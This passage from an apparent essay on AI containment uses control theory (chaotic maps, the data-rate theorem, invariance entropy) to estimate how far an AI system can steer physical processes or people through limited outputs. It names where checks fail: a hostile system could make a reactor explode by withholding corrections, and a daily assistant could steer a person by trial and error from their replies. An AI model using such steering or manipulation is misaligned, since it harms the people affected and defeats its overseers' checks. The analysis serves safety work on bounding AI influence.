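To steer the angle to a chosen endpoint, the system has to know where the angle would end up without a push. The first five binary digits after 20 steps are the 21st to 25th digits of the starting angle, so the system needs to measure that angle to about 2^-25, or one part in 34 million. It needs those 25 bits of information to choose its 5 bits of output well.

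Strictly, only the last five of those digits matter, because the map discards the first 20 before the endpoint. But an instrument that can read the 25th digit of an angle normally reads the earlier ones too. As few as five bits can be relevant, which agrees with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, but the measurement must still be precise to 25 digits.

A measurement's value falls quickly as it becomes less precise. An AI system that knows 23 digits can place the endpoint within a given eighth of the range, which is 3 bits of steering. With 20 digits, it can't tell which push is better and does no better than choosing at random. If the process runs for 30 steps instead of 20, the corresponding figures are 33 and 30 digits.

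The probability bound still holds in this chaotic system. A random push reaches any particular one of the 32 endpoints one time in 32, and a perfectly informed system reaches it every time, so the probability rises by exactly the factor of 2^5 that the bound allows. But chaos changes which outputs a checker has to take seriously. Without it, 32 pushes that differ by a few hundred-millionths would lead to practically the same result, so the checker could ignore the differences.

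### Holding a chaotic process still

Reaching a target once takes precise knowledge of one moment, but when Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to the logistic map, they found that staying there takes continuing measurements. They assumed that every available setting of r leaves the map chaotic, so each setting stretches small ranges of x. A controller that can't see x only adds to the disorder, and the best it can do is choose the setting that stretches least. To stop the uncertainty from growing, a controller has to receive at least as many bits per step as that setting's Lyapunov exponent.

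At r = 4 the exponent is 1 bit per step, so to keep x within an interval of width 0.01, the controller must measure x to within 0.005 at every step.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* checked this with about 10,000 simulated runs at each of four values of r between 3.595 and 3.929, where the exponents are between 0.25 and 0.79 bits per step. The Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method never held x more tightly than the theory allows. It came close to that limit with a sensor that rounds its readings, and did noticeably worse with one that adds random noise.

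The limit uses the average stretching over the whole map, so it slightly understates the information the controller needs near the target point, where the map stretches faster. At r = 3.929, each step there multiplies a small gap between the state and the target by 1.929, which is 0.95 bits per step compared with the average of 0.79. At r = 4 the two figures are the same.

### The data-rate theorem

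Control engineers have a more general result, the data-rate theorem, which gives the lowest rate at which information must flow from the sensor to the controller of an unstable system. Nair and Evans, Tatikonda and Mitter, and others proved versions of it, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) describes. For a linear system, in which effects are proportional to their causes, the rate R in bits per step must satisfy

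R ≥ the sum of log2|λ| over every direction in which deviations grow

where λ is the factor by which a deviation in that direction grows in one step. Directions in which deviations shrink don't count. If deviations double in one direction, quadruple in another and halve in a third, the minimum is 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a controller knows that a part is somewhere within a 1 cm range, and that deviations double at every step. After one step the range is 2 cm. One bit, indicating whether the part is in the left or right half, narrows the range back to 1 cm, and the controller can move the part accordingly. With less than one bit per step on average, the range grows without limit, whatever the controller does. Gupta and Murray, in *Information Theoretic Tools for Control*, point out that this minimum applies even if the connection never makes errors,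 and that any extra capacity improves the controller's performance.

The extra capacity matters a great deal once there is noise. In the one-direction case, if each step adds a random disturbance somewhere within a range of width w, the bound in Caltech's *Lecture quantization* means that no controller can guarantee to keep the part within a range narrower than

w / (1 − 2^−(R − H))

where H is the minimum rate. With one bit per step to spare, that is 2w. With a tenth of a bit to spare, it is about 15w.

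*Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) extended the theorem to nonlinear systems, including chaotic ones. Near a steady point, the minimum rate is the same sum, calculated from how fast deviations grow at that point. Farther away, the minimum rate depends on the controller's goal. In the paper's example, a chaotic map on the interval from 0 to 1 generates one bit of new information per step. Keeping the state somewhere in that interval takes no information, so a process can be chaotic without being hard to keep within bounds.

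The minimum rate is often very low. Deviations from an orbit like ISEE-3's first one double roughly every 16 days, so the theorem requires only about 23 bits a year to keep a spacecraft there, plus whatever the noise adds.

### How long a single message lasts

Suppose a system sends one n-bit message that sets out all future corrections, and nobody looks at the process again. Some states of the process need one sequence of corrections and some need another, so the message has to pick a suitable sequence for the state the process is actually in. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) defines invariance entropy, h, as the rate at which the number of sequences needed to cover every starting state grows with time. For T steps this number is roughly 2^(hT), and an n-bit message can select at most 2^n sequences. So the message works for about

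T = n / h

steps. With the logistic map at r = 4, a 10-bit message can hold x near 0.75 for about ten steps. For the spacecraft, ten bits would last about 160 days. A system that already knew the state exactly would gain nothing beyond this, because the limit comes from how much of its knowledge fits into the message.

The estimate assumes that the process could start anywhere in the permitted region. If the operators have already brought it into a part of the region 1,000 times narrower, the same message lasts about 10/h steps longer. The formula also describes long periods. The exact rate can depend on how strictly the process must stay in the region. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (2026) constructs cases where keeping a process exactly inside a region needs a different rate from keeping it arbitrarily close to the region.

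A system that keeps observing and answering avoids this limit, because each answer can use fresh measurements. At one bit per step, it can continue for 1,000 steps, though it will have sent 1,000 bits by then. A short program can also avoid the limit if it reads a sensor itself, as the 56-bit program that controls the laboratory's valve does.

By the data-rate theorem, a system that can send fewer bits per minute than an unstable process requires can't hold that process in a chosen state for long, however intelligent it is. A checker can rely on this limit when the harm consists of keeping something where it wouldn't stay naturally, but not when the harm is a loss of control. A reaction vessel that tends to overheat needs a steady flow of corrections to stay safe, so a hostile system controlling it can make it explode by sending none. Reaching a dangerous state briefly is also much easier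 than staying there, and is often enough to cause harm.

Delaying the system's measurements has a similar effect. In the logistic map, a ten-step delay forces the controller to measure about 1,000 times more precisely to get the same result, because its error doubles ten times before it can act. An hour's delay would make it impossible to control a laser this way but would barely affect the spacecraft.

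### Which settings are like the laboratory

The laboratory cases have a few unstable directions, a sensor that takes readings faster than errors grow, a control that directly affects the process, and no serious penalty for waiting or failing. A factory's reaction vessel has most of these features. If an AI system reads the vessel's temperature every second and sets its valves, the checker should assume that the system can steer the reaction, even if it is chaotic. Lasers, electronic circuits and spacecraft with regular tracking are similar. Limiting each answer to one bit does little to prevent such steering, because correcting a second's worth of error growth may take far less than one bit.

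The list of 1,024 compounds is different, because the system answers once and the result appears months later. If any chaotic process lies between the number it gives and the effects, the system needs precise enough information about the starting state to predict the whole path, as with the 25 digits. Asking the system for a new compound every morning, and giving it the previous day's test results, would make this case somewhat more like the factory.

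Weather is harder to steer than a chaotic system in a laboratory. Errors in the atmosphere grow in a great many directions at once, and the minimum data rate for holding all of it in a chosen state is a sum over those directions. Measurements are sparse, and an output that reaches the air only through a sneeze or a chemist's movements is very different from the push that a calculation would call for. These obstacles would be smaller if a company installed thousands of devices that could heat or cool the air and let an AI system run them from live radar, but even then the simulations give little reason to expect reliable control.

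People are harder to classify. Nobody has shown that a conversation is chaotic in the technical sense or measured how quickly small differences in one grow. But unlike a one-time oracle, an assistant that talks to the same person every day gets a fresh observation after each message, so it doesn't need to predict the effect of a tone of voice through a long chain of events. If a remark doesn't have the intended effect, the assistant can see this in the reply and try another. A checker who is relying on people being unpredictable should therefore ask how often the system gets replies from them.
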